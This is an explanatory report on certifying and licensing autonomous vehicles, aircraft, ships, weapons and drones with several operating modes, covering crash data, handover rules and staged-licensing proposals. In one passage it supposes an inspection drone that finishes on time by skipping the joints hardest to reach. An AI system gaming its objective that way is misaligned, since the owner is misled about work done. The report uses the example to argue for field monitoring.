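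NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software to give drivers more warnings. Crashes continued, so NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate. In October 2025 it began investigating about 2.9 million cars with Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still requires a supervising driver, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights.

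These numbers are crash counts, not crash rates. NHTSA does not publish how many miles drivers cover with each system on, and it warns that companies differ in how much they learn about crashes. A car that automatically transmits data after an airbag opens will add more crashes to the count than an equally dangerous car without a data connection. Even with connected cars, companies can miss crashes that do not trigger an airbag. NHTSA also relaxed its reporting requirements in June 2025, so a fall in the count after that date could be partly due to the change in requirements.

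Total mileage would not be enough either. Suppose that drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four in cities, whether or not they use assistance. If 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the rates are 1.3 crashes per million miles with assistance and 3.1 without. Assistance would seem to prevent more than half of all crashes, although it prevents none. A fair comparison needs mileage for each mode, separated at least by type of road, and ideally by weather, driver and age of the car. It also needs to compare crashes of equal severity, because police records of manual driving include minor collisions that a car's automatic reports may leave out.

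### Remote help for robotaxis

A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel can send a request for help to a remote worker when its software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed. This remote assistance is another interaction mode, with transitions into and out of it, even though companies often describe their cars as fully autonomous.

These workers usually have limited authority. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, said in 2024 that its staff respond to requests from the car and can suggest a path, while the car's software controls the driving and can reject the suggestion. This avoids the danger of driving a car over a delayed video link, but the advice can still be wrong. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect instruction, and a moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell.

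Cars can also use remote assistance very often. Cruise, a rival robotaxi service that General Motors has since closed, said in November 2023 that its cars received remote assistance for 2% to 4% of their driving time, with a session beginning about every four to five miles. At that rate, 100,000 miles of driving would include 20,000 to 25,000 sessions, plenty to measure how often workers give bad advice.

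These figures do not measure how often the cars needed help, just as counting interruptions of a coding agent does not measure how often it needed help. Cruise said its cars often asked before they were sure they would need an answer. An authority would therefore want a log of each request, the reason for it, the worker's answer, the delay, and what the car would have done without the answer. It would also want to know how many cars each worker serves when many ask at once, as they might in a power cut that disables traffic lights. The fleet's crash rate depends on both the cars and the remote staff, so it would no longer apply if the company halved the staff.

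### Accidents that never happened

Investigators can identify the mode that contributed to a crash, but hardly anyone records the crashes that a mode prevented. When the 777's autothrottle activates automatically and adds thrust, the flight usually lands normally. Accident records therefore include Asiana 214, in which this function was unavailable, but not the flights on which it may have saved an inattentive crew. Anyone relying only on those records would overestimate the harm from having several modes.

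The FAA's working group credits improvements in flight path automation with a significant part in airlines' safety record. Some of the major incidents it examined ended safely because of what the pilots did. Training and terrain warnings also improved over the same period, so the overall safety trend cannot show how much any one mode contributed.

Logging every activation would help, but the logs would not show what people would have done without the extra mode. Suppose that a low-speed protection activates 1,000 times in ten million flights. If pilots would have recovered by themselves in 99.9% of those cases, the protection prevented one accident on average, but if the rate was 99.99%, it prevented 0.1. The log would be identical in both cases, and no realistic simulator study could distinguish the two recovery rates.

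Companies that update software remotely could do better by giving a new mode or warning to a randomly chosen half of their cars first and comparing all crashes in the two halves, including those in manual driving. The comparison would reflect both the accidents that the mode prevented and those it caused, without anyone having to classify them. Detecting a difference in deaths would take a very large fleet. A smaller fleet could reveal a difference in hard braking or minor collisions, which are more common, but a mode that reduces those could still increase fatal crashes.

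## What certification rules require for each mode

Authorities must approve or reject a system before anyone knows how many accidents its modes will cause or prevent. Their rules set out what manufacturers must show in advance, but few address each mode separately. The US rule for flight decks describes how equipment should behave towards its crew in any mode. The UN rule for self-driving on motorways sets the timing of one particular handover to the second. Under the newest UN rules, the manufacturer must argue that the whole system is safe enough.

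These documents also differ in legal force. Manufacturers must comply with a regulation, but they can depart from an advisory circular or guidebook if they satisfy the authority in another way. In aviation, much of the detail about modes is only advisory.

### Modes on the flight deck

The main US rule on how an airliner's equipment should work with its crew is 14 CFR 25.1302, which dates from May 2013. The version in force in August 2026, published in the eCFR as *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the applicant to show that trained pilots can safely do all their tasks with the equipment, "individually and in combination" with other flight deck equipment. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and the crew must be able to intervene. Pilots must also be aware of the effects of their actions where safety depends on it, and have some means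 of managing the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

The rule applies coactive design's three conditions only to the aircraft, which must be observable, predictable and directable for the pilots. It does not require the aircraft to detect what the pilots are doing.

The rule doesn't contain the word "mode". The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), an advisory circular, applies it to modes in some detail:

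- The current mode should stay on display at all times.
- When pilots select or arm a mode, the display should make them aware of the effect.
- When a mode changes without a command from the crew, the display should make that clear too.
- The action that arms or disengages a mode should not depend on which mode the system is in.

The regulation for autopilots and autothrottles, 14 CFR 25.1329, requires a display of the current mode, armed modes, and mode transitions and reversions. It also limits how far the aircraft may depart from its flight path when an automatic function disengages.

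Rule 25.1302 appeared two months before the Asiana crash and long after the FAA had certified the 777, so it played no part in the approval of the autothrottle's HOLD mode. Under the rule, Boeing could have pointed out that the display showed the mode change. It would have had more trouble arguing that the behaviour was predictable, since an FAA test pilot had predicted it wrongly and the FAA circular lists inaccurate expectations after a mode change among the known sources of difficulty. But neither the rule nor the circular states how many pilots have to predict correctly, so the officials who accepted HOLD on the 787 could have accepted it again under the new rule.

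The FAA circular also exempts systems that need little or no human interaction from the requirement for predictable behaviour. Its examples include engine controllers and yaw dampers, which suppress an aircraft's tendency to swing from side to side. The exemption is sensible for a yaw damper, but it would be a poor precedent for a machine that works alone for hours and then hands control to a person, because that person has to predict its behaviour with no recent practice.

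### What counts as evidence on the flight deck

The circular describes five ways to show compliance: a statement that the design resembles an approved one, a description of the design, an analysis, an evaluation and a test. An evaluation may use a mock-up or simulator that differs from the final product, and FAA officials generally don't attend. A test requires the real design or a simulator that conforms to it, and an FAA official attends. The FAA expects to apply more scrutiny to features that are more novel, complex and integrated.

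An extra mode could therefore need anything from a few pages of comparison to a series of test flights. If it closely resembles a mode on an earlier aircraft, the applicant may be able to rely on the resemblance, which requires no participants. The FAA warns applicants to be careful with this method because two features it approved on different aircraft may be incompatible on the same flight deck, and a change to one feature may require changes to others. For a new way of managing displays, the circular rules out analysis as the only evidence and calls for simulation or flight tests of typical situations.

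Certification rules do not produce a failure rate for mode confusion, so an authority has no figure to weigh against the benefit of a mode. For hardware, engineers customarily aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The FAA states that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew errors or every sequence of events that might include them. It therefore asks for a methodical assessment of errors, separate from the numerical safety analysis.

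### EASA's levels for artificial intelligence

Europe has a counterpart to 25.1302, and its regulator, EASA, is adding a framework for machine learning. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of a concept paper, sorts systems by who decides and who acts:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Provides information or suggestions | Takes every decision and action |
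| 2A, cooperation | Performs tasks in a predefined division of work | Oversees, and can override at any time |
| 2B, collaboration | Works towards a shared goal, with tasks changing hands in real time | Shares the work, and can override at any time |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors from a distance |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

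The distinction between cooperation (level 2A) and collaboration (level 2B) matters most to testers. EASA calls the full set of tasks that could go to either the person or the system the allocation scheme, and the division of those tasks at a given moment the allocation pattern. The scheme is fixed at both levels, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. In EASA's example for both levels, a system that controls altitude might handle only speed during the cruise, but flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed during the initial climb.

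If each of those five tasks can go to either party, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign them. A 2A system might use two of these, which testers can treat as two modes. A 2B system could in principle use all 32 and move between them in an unplanned order. A rule requiring evidence for each mode would suit the 2A system well but be nearly unworkable for the 2B system.

EASA also requires each task to belong to one party at a time. In its example of collaboration, the AI controls speed during a descent while the pilot controls attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. This rule keeps responsibilities clear, but it suits shared control poorly. When the inspection drone swerves while its pilot is steering, both are controlling the same movement. The designers could call steering and obstacle avoidance separate tasks, but the division would be mainly nominal.

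EASA also limits where manufacturers may use machine learning. Aviation engineers give each piece of software or hardware an assurance level, with A and B for those whose failure could have the worst consequences. EASA will initially reject systems whose learned parts contain items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. The limit depends on the consequences of failure rather than the mode, so EASA would accept a learned component that collaborates closely with the crew on a minor function before it accepted one that only advises them on a critical function.

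None of this is binding law yet. The second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, is guidance that EASA can apply through the conditions for an individual project. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage proposal, with three months for comments. On 3 June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which it says covers Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) still listed both documents as proposals in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

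The conference paper suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, including whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. EASA adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The Uber safety driver's role, for example, would not have counted as realistic.

### Ten seconds to take over a car

The clearest rule about a single transition is in UN Regulation 157, issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations many countries outside Europe also apply. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorway-type roads and the driver may do something else. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

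Britain's vehicle approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* that an ALKS performs the driving task "instead of the driver" while it is on. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Amendments set out in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* took effect in January 2023, raising the limit to 130 km/h and adding lane changes.

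When the car needs the driver back, it issues a transition demand, and a fixed sequence begins:

- Displays that the driver was using for anything other than driving switch off at once, as UNECE requires.
- The warning becomes more intense within 4 seconds.
- If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a stop. It may not begin this until 10 seconds after the demand, unless there is a severe failure.
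- During the manoeuvre, the car normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

The car keeps driving itself throughout. Before a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, it has to issue the demand early enough to stop in time if nobody responds. With speed v, waiting time T and braking a, the distance it needs is:

vT + v² / 2a

At 60 km/h, the car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds and another 35 while braking, a total of 202 metres. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 while braking, a total of 524. Raising the speed limit therefore multiplied the distance by about 2.6, although the driver still has 10 seconds.

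In an unplanned event, the car may not have that distance. If it is travelling at 130 km/h and detects an obstruction 200 metres ahead, the car will reach it in 5.5 seconds unless it slows down, so it cannot count on the driver to deal with the obstruction. The 10 seconds protect people only if the car can keep driving safely for that long after recognising that it needs help.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. At least two separate signs, such as a blink or a deliberate movement, must have confirmed this within the previous 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car gives a warning, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a transition demand. If a driver fell asleep just after the last sign, the car could travel for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the demand, and another 10 before it started to brake. At 130 km/h, it would cover about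 2.1 kilometres in those 55 seconds and the braking that followed, with nobody able to take over.

One engineer can check most of these requirements by sitting in the car and ignoring its demands to take over. The engineer can time the warnings and measure the braking, then repeat the test, this time taking the wheel after two seconds or unfastening the seat belt. These tests don't measure how often ordinary drivers respond. If 10,000 cars each issued one demand a day and drivers missed 1 in 200, 50 cars a day would stop on motorways, some of them perhaps in a live lane.

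A driver can also respond without understanding the situation. Holding the wheel and looking at the road is enough to end the demand to take over, even if the driver hasn't noticed a motorcycle alongside. The regulation handles the timing of the transfer well, but it has no comparable measure of whether the driver knows what is happening.

As first adopted, Regulation 157 also barred the car, when the system switched off, from automatically entering another mode that continuously steers or controls the speed. This prevented drivers who had just taken over from believing they were doing all the driving while the car was still doing part of it.

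### Assistance that looks like self-driving

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which EU records list as in force, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and keeps watching the road. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, warn them if they are not, and respond by itself if the warnings fail. Manufacturers must not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do.

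A single car could have systems approved under both regulations. They would feel much the same on a motorway, because the car would steer and keep its distance with either one, but the driver could read a message in the self-driving mode and would have to watch the road in the assisting mode. The dangerous error is to believe the car is driving itself when it is only assisting. Separate approvals cover how each system behaves, but the likelihood of this error depends on how well drivers can tell the two modes apart.

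### A safety case for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for cars that can drive with nobody at the wheel, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules' central requirement is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the January draft, contrasts this with a single performance figure that every vehicle has to meet.

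The manufacturer must also run a safety management system and test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring it and report the findings. For a system with several modes, data from this monitoring can replace the initial guess at the operational profile.

The rules have two versions with different legal effects. One is a UN Regulation, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. New UN Regulations take effect only after a six-month period for objections, so this one could not have been in force in October 2026. Regulation 157, for example, was adopted in June 2020 and took effect in January 2021. The other version is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries have to write into their own law. Doing so in the United States would not introduce approval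 before sale, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

The rules apply to the system while it is driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an active system performs all the tactical and operational functions of driving. Older regulations still govern the rest of the car, and many were evidently hard to apply without a driver. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that expert groups had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 existing regulations by June 2026, and that the issues they had to settle included how to define user roles.

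The requirements for fallback, which is what happens when the system cannot continue, were not settled until late in the process. The amendments GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the final text in June 2026 include changes to the fallback requirements and to data recording. The motoring federation FIA supports the rules, but its advocacy director calls them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*.

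### Ships that change mode during a voyage

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, gather experience with it, and then bring a mandatory code into force in January 2032. Until then, there is no binding international code for these ships, and the country where a ship is registered has to apply the existing conventions to it.

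In an earlier review, the IMO distinguished four degrees of autonomy: a crewed ship with some automated processes, a remotely controlled ship with a crew aboard, a remotely controlled ship with no crew aboard, and a fully autonomous ship. It recognised that one ship could operate at several of them during a single voyage. For example, a ship might leave port under its crew's control, cross open water autonomously and be controlled remotely near the coast.

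IMO's committees tied responsibility to a person rather than to a mode. Every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be ashore and should be able to intervene in any mode when necessary. Drafts of the code also define an operational envelope (the conditions in which the ship can operate safely) and a fallback state for when the ship cannot stay within it.

These rules are clearer about who is responsible than about whether that person can act. For example, a master ashore may be responsible for a ship whose satellite link has just failed. The ship's fallback state then matters more than the master's right to intervene, and it has to suit the location, since drifting may be safe in mid-ocean but not in a busy strait.

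### When a mode changes the legal category of a weapon

Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense revised in January 2023, binds the department but does not directly bind manufacturers. It distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further intervention. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means a person can stop them.

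Weapons must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Their interfaces must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from that senior review only if it has no mode designed to work as an autonomous weapon. Adding one such mode can therefore move the whole weapon into another category, even if operators would rarely use that mode. Few other rules have such a direct consequence for adding a mode. This rule gives designers a reason to leave out a mode they do not need, and perhaps also to describe a borderline mode as semi-autonomous.

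The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives test teams practical advice but is not binding. It recommends formal verification, structured assurance arguments, adversarial testing and instruments that record a machine's decisions. It states that models and measures of human-autonomy teaming for the department are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Guidance from April 2024 on human-systems testing is also advisory.

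The guidebook's scope is hard to apply to a machine with several modes. It covers autonomous systems that team with people, but not the automation of tasks in human-operated systems. For the inspection drone, autonomous inspection would clearly be in scope and manual control would clearly be out of scope. Shared control could be either, although the switches between all three modes are part of the same software.

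### Whose performance the rules test

Most of these rules require evidence about the machine but let the applicant rely on assumptions about the person using it. Under rule 25.1302, the applicant may assume that the crew is trained on the equipment. The FAA tells applicants to consider who will take part in an evaluation and how much training they need first, but it sets no minimum number of participants. A manufacturer could test a new mode on its own pilots, who know it far better than an airline pilot will after a short course.

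Military operational testing comes closest to requiring test participants who represent real users. US law defines its purpose as determining whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users in combat. But a few crews on a test range may not include anyone who is exhausted or new to the unit.

Realistic tests with people also have limits that no rule can remove. The FAA calls flight testing the most realistic environment, but notes that it gives testers the least control over conditions and that some situations are too dangerous to create. In a simulator, testers can make the cameras fail in a gust as often as they like, but the test is less realistic because nobody is in danger. For rare transitions, a simulator is usually the only practical choice.

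### Cost and readiness

There seems to be no published figure for the cost of certifying one additional mode. The earlier calculation for the drone's fifth mode gives only the number of extra trials, and the cost in practice would vary greatly. A mode that copies an approved one could pass because of the similarity, while a new mode with a learned component might need its own series of simulator tests.

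Authorities could start to fill this gap without demanding commercial secrets by asking applicants to report simulator hours, flight hours and the number of participants for each mode, then publishing the averages. Without such figures, nobody can check whether better performance justifies the harder testing.

The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) names verification, certification, trust and the decisions of adaptive or nondeterministic systems as the four hardest barriers to autonomy in civil aviation. Traditional methods rely on a given input producing a predictable output, which adaptive systems do not guarantee. The committee wanted testers to judge such systems by whether they consistently produce acceptable outcomes across representative conditions.

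The National Research Council warned that people and machines would have to work together in ways that nobody had yet identified, and that careless designs would in effect make the person the last safeguard when automation failed. In 2022 its parent body, the National Academies, published *Human-AI Teaming*, a research agenda for the Air Force that called for testbeds and better measures of team performance. In 2025 the Department of Defense's guidebook still described measures of team performance as immature.

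Some of the 2014 list is out of date. EASA has since developed detailed methods for checking training data and the robustness of learned models, and UNECE has agreed on a way to approve driverless cars. There has been less progress on certifying people and machines working together than on certifying the machines alone. EASA also excludes learned components from the most critical functions, which shows that it does not yet consider its methods sufficient there.

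### Three ways to regulate modes

An authority can certify each mode, certify the whole concept of operations, or forbid the modes that are too hard to test. Most of the rules above mix these approaches, but each approach has a clear example.

Regulation 157 comes close to certifying a single mode. This works because the designers can isolate that mode. The car uses it on one type of road, below a fixed speed, and with a timed procedure for leaving it. Testers therefore know exactly what to measure, and a manufacturer can improve another mode without reopening the approval. The approach is much weaker when modes affect each other, as when a route from an earlier flight stays in the drone's memory. It hardly applies to EASA's Level 2B, which has no fixed list of who does what.

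The UN safety case is the best example of certifying the whole operation. It can cover things that belong to no single mode, such as the staffing of remote assistance. But the manufacturer writes the argument, and the authority needs enough expertise to find what is missing. Boeing also persuaded the FAA with a reasoned defence of HOLD. A safety case also depends on its assumptions, so adding a mode could undermine seemingly unrelated parts of the argument.

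Some manufacturers want airliners to have a mode that is forbidden, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. An EASA study could not show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, and Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that pilots' associations consider the concept not ready. The associations have jobs to protect, but the burden of proof was on those who wanted the change. Forbidding this mode sacrifices little safety, because the existing arrangement is available and has a very good record.

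The same reasoning does not justify forbidding the drone's manual control. Pilots rarely use that mode, which makes it hard to test, but it may be the only way to save the drone when something else has failed. Forbidding it would shorten the test plan but make the drone more dangerous. The FAA also warns that too many protections against error can prevent crews from using their judgement in situations the designers did not foresee, and that crews may find ways around protections that become a nuisance.

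The best default is probably to certify the whole operation, but to require separate tests of the mode logic and set fixed time limits for handovers in which seconds matter. Prohibition is most useful for individual transitions that have a safe alternative. For example, an authority could forbid the drone to switch directly from manual control to autonomous inspection within five metres of a structure, and require the pilot to back away and hover first. The pilot would lose a few seconds when nothing was urgent, and could still take manual control at any time.

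## Proposals to license autonomous systems step by step

An authority that lacks evidence about some of a system's modes can still permit the others, then add the rest as evidence comes in. Many places license young drivers this way. Tate and colleagues describe Maryland's rules as of 2016. A new driver had an 18-month provisional period, which restarted after any accident or driving offence. For the first 151 days, the driver needed a qualified supervisor to carry passengers under 18 from outside the family. The driver could drive alone between midnight and 5 a.m. only for certain purposes, such as getting to work.

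Evidence-based licensure, which Tate and colleagues proposed to the Air Force, applies the step-by-step licensing of teenage drivers to machines. But authorities developed the rules for teenagers by watching a great many of them drive, and they have no comparable experience with a new kind of drone.

### From requirements to a licence

Under the scheme, developers first write requirements that state what the system must do and what they assume about its surroundings and the people who will work with it. They then derive test oracles from these requirements. Tate and colleagues warn that development programmes rarely produce requirements complete and unambiguous enough for this.

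Each important requirement then becomes a dependability case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For the inspection drone, one claim could be that under shared control in light wind, it never comes within two metres of a structure. The evidence might be simulator runs, flights at a padded mast, and a proof about the mode logic. The argument would have to explain why a drone that stops in front of a mast will also stop in front of a thin steel cable.

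Testers use the same oracles to score the system throughout development. They first run the real software in a simulated world, where idealised behaviour stands in for parts that do not exist yet. They add real hardware and people as these become available. Engineers have to plan for this from the start, because a late change to the architecture can invalidate proofs that depended on the earlier design.

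The licence covers only the missions and conditions for which the cases are convincing. In one of Tate and colleagues' examples, wind pushes a reconnaissance drone off its path and disrupts its estimate of its own speed. This matters most near trees and poles. Its first licence might cover light wind over flat ground. The next would allow either stronger wind or obstacles, but not both, and the last would allow general use.

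A system can enter service as soon as its licensed missions are useful enough on their own. Testing continues while it is in service, and the authority can widen or narrow the licence based on records from the field. If monitoring shows that the system's decisions increasingly differ from the oracles' recommendations, the authority can recall it. A system that learns in service needs to be relicensed from time to time, and if its behaviour has deteriorated, engineers may be able to reset it to its original state.

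### Four kinds of evidence

Tate and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that count towards a licence, beyond simply passing tests.

The first is evidence from design, which usually means formal proofs that the system has certain properties. Here the oracle checks that the engineers applied the method correctly.

The second is historical consistency, a long record of stable or improving scores. Suppose the drone mishandled 8% of handovers in its first year of development, 3% in its second and 0.5% in its third. Tate and colleagues would find this more convincing than a single good result at the end. The record is weaker evidence if developers have spent those three years adjusting the software to the same tests, so testers should withhold some test situations from the developers.

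The third kind is successful correction. When repairs remove faults without causing new ones, the developers evidently understand why their system behaves as it does. This is persuasive for ordinary code but less so for a neural network, because retraining can remove an error without anyone knowing why it occurred.

The fourth is demonstrated robustness, meaning acceptable behaviour in conditions the system has not met before. Tate and colleagues consider it much stronger evidence than success in a planned mission. But a licence keeps the system in familiar conditions, so operating within it produces little evidence of this kind. For example, flying a drone only in light wind doesn't test how it behaves in a gale. To widen the licence, testers still have to fly the drone outside it, under closer supervision.

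Tate and colleagues do not say how much weight each kind of evidence should carry. They acknowledge that even safety research, the most advanced part of the field, had few concrete methods for turning evidence into arguments. Two authorities could therefore reasonably reach different decisions from the same evidence.

### A licence for the inspection drone

An authority could license the inspection drone in three stages. The conditions below are invented, and the counts are again based on the assumption that each mode and each transition needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

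| Stage | Modes added | Main conditions | New items to test | New trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual control, supervised waypoint flight | Daylight, light wind, at least ten metres from structures | 2 modes, 2 transitions | 11,980 |
| 2 | Shared control | Daylight, light wind, down to two metres | 1 mode, 4 transitions | 14,975 |
| 3 | Autonomous inspection | As for shared control, but only at concrete bridges | 1 mode, 6 transitions | 20,965 |

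The total is 47,920 trials, the same as for licensing all four modes at once. But licensing in stages lets operators start work after a quarter of the trials. At ten trials a day, they would wait a little over three years instead of 13.

The drone's automatic switches between modes partly determine the order in which the modes can be licensed. When its battery is low, the drone switches from any other mode to supervised waypoint flight, so the first licence has to cover that mode. The drone switches from autonomous inspection to shared control when its cameras lose sight of the structure, so shared control has to be licensed before autonomous inspection.

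Some evidence from first-stage flights carries over to later stages. The flights show how steadily the drone holds its position, how often the radio link drops and whether the battery gauge is accurate, all of which matter in every mode. They provide no evidence about obstacle detection, because neither of the first two modes uses it.

Evidence also builds up much faster in service. Fifty drones that each make four flights a day complete 2,995 flights in 15 days, while a test team making ten flights a day would need 300 days. But early users and anyone under the bridge bear the risk. If the drone's true failure rate is one in 200 flights, there will be about 15 failures in those 15 days. The first stage also has no obstacle protection. It comes first because its modes are the easiest to test, although some pilots would be safer with a version of shared control that nobody has finished testing.

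Transitions between modes cause trouble when the modes have different limits. In the second stage, a pilot may bring the drone within two metres of a girder in shared control, but testers tried manual control only at ten metres or more. If the obstacle sensors fail and the pilot takes over, the drone is in a licensed mode at a distance where nobody has tested that mode. Testers need to try this switch at two metres, with pilots who are not expecting it. They also need to test the low-battery rule from under the bridge, since a route home that is clear from open air may run into the deck from there.

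A later stage can weaken the evidence from an earlier one. Pilots fly by hand often in the first stage, but after a year of autonomous inspection they will be out of practice, and the old results for manual control will overstate their performance. The authority could require a minimum number of manual flights each month.

Updates reopen different parts of the licence:

- A new crack detector reopens autonomous inspection if it influences where the drone flies. If it only labels photographs after landing, testers just need to check the labels.
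- A heavier camera lengthens the stopping distance, which reopens shared control and autonomous inspection, and probably the wind limit in every mode.
- A new screen layout reopens all the transitions, because pilots use the screen to tell which mode they are in.
- Giving each pilot two drones reopens everything, even though the drones are the same as before.

Tate and colleagues call step-by-step licensing a "double effort", because engineers have to make each change and then license the system again. Retesting autonomous inspection and its six transitions would take nearly six years at ten trials a day. A manufacturer that updates its software every three months would replace each version before testers had finished even this one part of the retesting. Staged licensing of such a product is practical only if simulation and earlier evidence can replace most of the new trials.

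### When licensed parts are unsafe together

Reusing earlier evidence means reasoning from the parts of a system to the whole, which Tate and colleagues consider one of the main unsolved problems. In their example, a delivery drone has one licensed component that works out its location and another that plans a path along major roads and avoids fixed obstacles such as trees and wires. Each component deserves its licence, but together they might fly the drone into a car coming along the road, because neither licence covers moving obstacles.

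Once someone has thought of moving cars, the designers have two simple remedies. They could add a component licensed to detect and avoid cars, or use a map that shows moving cars, with a planner licensed to handle updates at the rate they arrive.

A combined system can also be licensed only for conditions that its most limited part can handle. Tate and colleagues describe a driverless lorry whose navigation software works on many kinds of terrain but whose drivetrain is only suitable for smooth tarmac, so the lorry can be licensed only for smooth tarmac. Engineers can find this limit by taking the conditions common to all the parts' licences, but this would not have revealed the package drone's hazard, which was missing from both licences.

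Tate and colleagues propose a table of what each part requires from the others and what it guarantees in return, to check whether the parts fit together. Their lorry example shows how a mismatch can be missed. The component that locates stop signs requires reliable detection at 40 metres but guarantees a position at 50 metres, which the decision to brake depends on. This works because the detector happens to be reliable at 50 metres. If engineers replaced it with one that was reliable only at 40, every stated requirement would still be met, but the lorry might start braking ten metres too late.

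Even when the parts are compatible, their failure rates add up. If a flight depends on ten components and each fails in 1 flight in 1,000, as many as 1 flight in 100 may fail. To guarantee fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 flights for the whole drone, each component would need a rate below 1 in 10,000, and showing this takes about 30,000 trials per component without a failure. Licensing parts separately saves work when manufacturers reuse them in many products, but it can require a lot of testing to license a single product.

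### Dynamic certification

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes a similar scheme that begins before the machine is built. The authority approves pairs of a use and a context, such as delivering packages in a suburb, and keeps revising the list. Designers start with a mathematical model and revise the design while changes are still easy. Testers then put the real system into deliberately difficult situations under close control, and finally monitor it in ordinary use. An unexpected finding at any stage can send the system back to an earlier one.

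The last stage is necessary because some failures appear only with untrained users. A machine can work exactly as designed and still not meet its user's standard of success. For instance, the inspection drone might finish on time by skipping the joints that are hardest to reach, even though the bridge's owner cares most about those joints.

Bakirtzis and colleagues are encouraged by how the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, first for limited uses and later for wider ones. The comparison has limits, because people under a delivery drone usually have not agreed to take part, as patients in a drug trial have. Software also changes after approval, unlike a drug's formula.

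They tried the modelling stage on a simulated delivery drone that shares a small grid of streets with a delivery robot on the ground. At each step the drone loses its radio connection with probability p₁ and must then land where it is. It regains the connection with probability p₂. The mission succeeds if the drone reaches its goal without ever landing on the robot's square. A program computes the flight strategy most likely to succeed for each pair of values of p₁ and p₂.

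If the two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, are equal, the best strategy succeeds at least about 93% of the time, whatever their value. If later tests showed that they differ, the designers would recalculate. They might then permit flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15, which the drone could meet in suburbs but not in cities. For cities, they could add radio masts or let the drone land on roofs. If it can land on roofs, the drone can succeed for any values of p₁ and p₂, but it may have to wait so long that its battery becomes a new concern.

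The example shows how an authority could derive a licence condition from a model, but it is much weaker evidence that the resulting licence would be safe. Bakirtzis and colleagues argue that a machine which fails in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in the real one. That seems right, but a machine could succeed in the model and still fail in the real world. The model also has no human operator, so it leaves out mode confusion and handovers.

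### Clearing a helicopter to choose where it lands

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu consider letting an autonomous system decide where to land a large helicopter on unprepared ground, a decision the US Navy reserves for qualified pilots. They would let the system choose freely within fixed limits. If it reached a limit during the approach, it would abandon the landing and return to a set point. On an empty football field, for example, it could land anywhere between the 15-yard lines, and officials would not need to predict the spot.

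The machine makes eight checks based on a procedure that Navy pilots already use:

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size | A clear circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees front to back and 2 degrees side to side |
| Obstructions | None that would prevent a safe landing |
| Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind below 5 knots |
| Power | A margin of 10% throughout the approach |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
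| Way in | A valid route to a hover above the site |
| Way out | A valid escape route |

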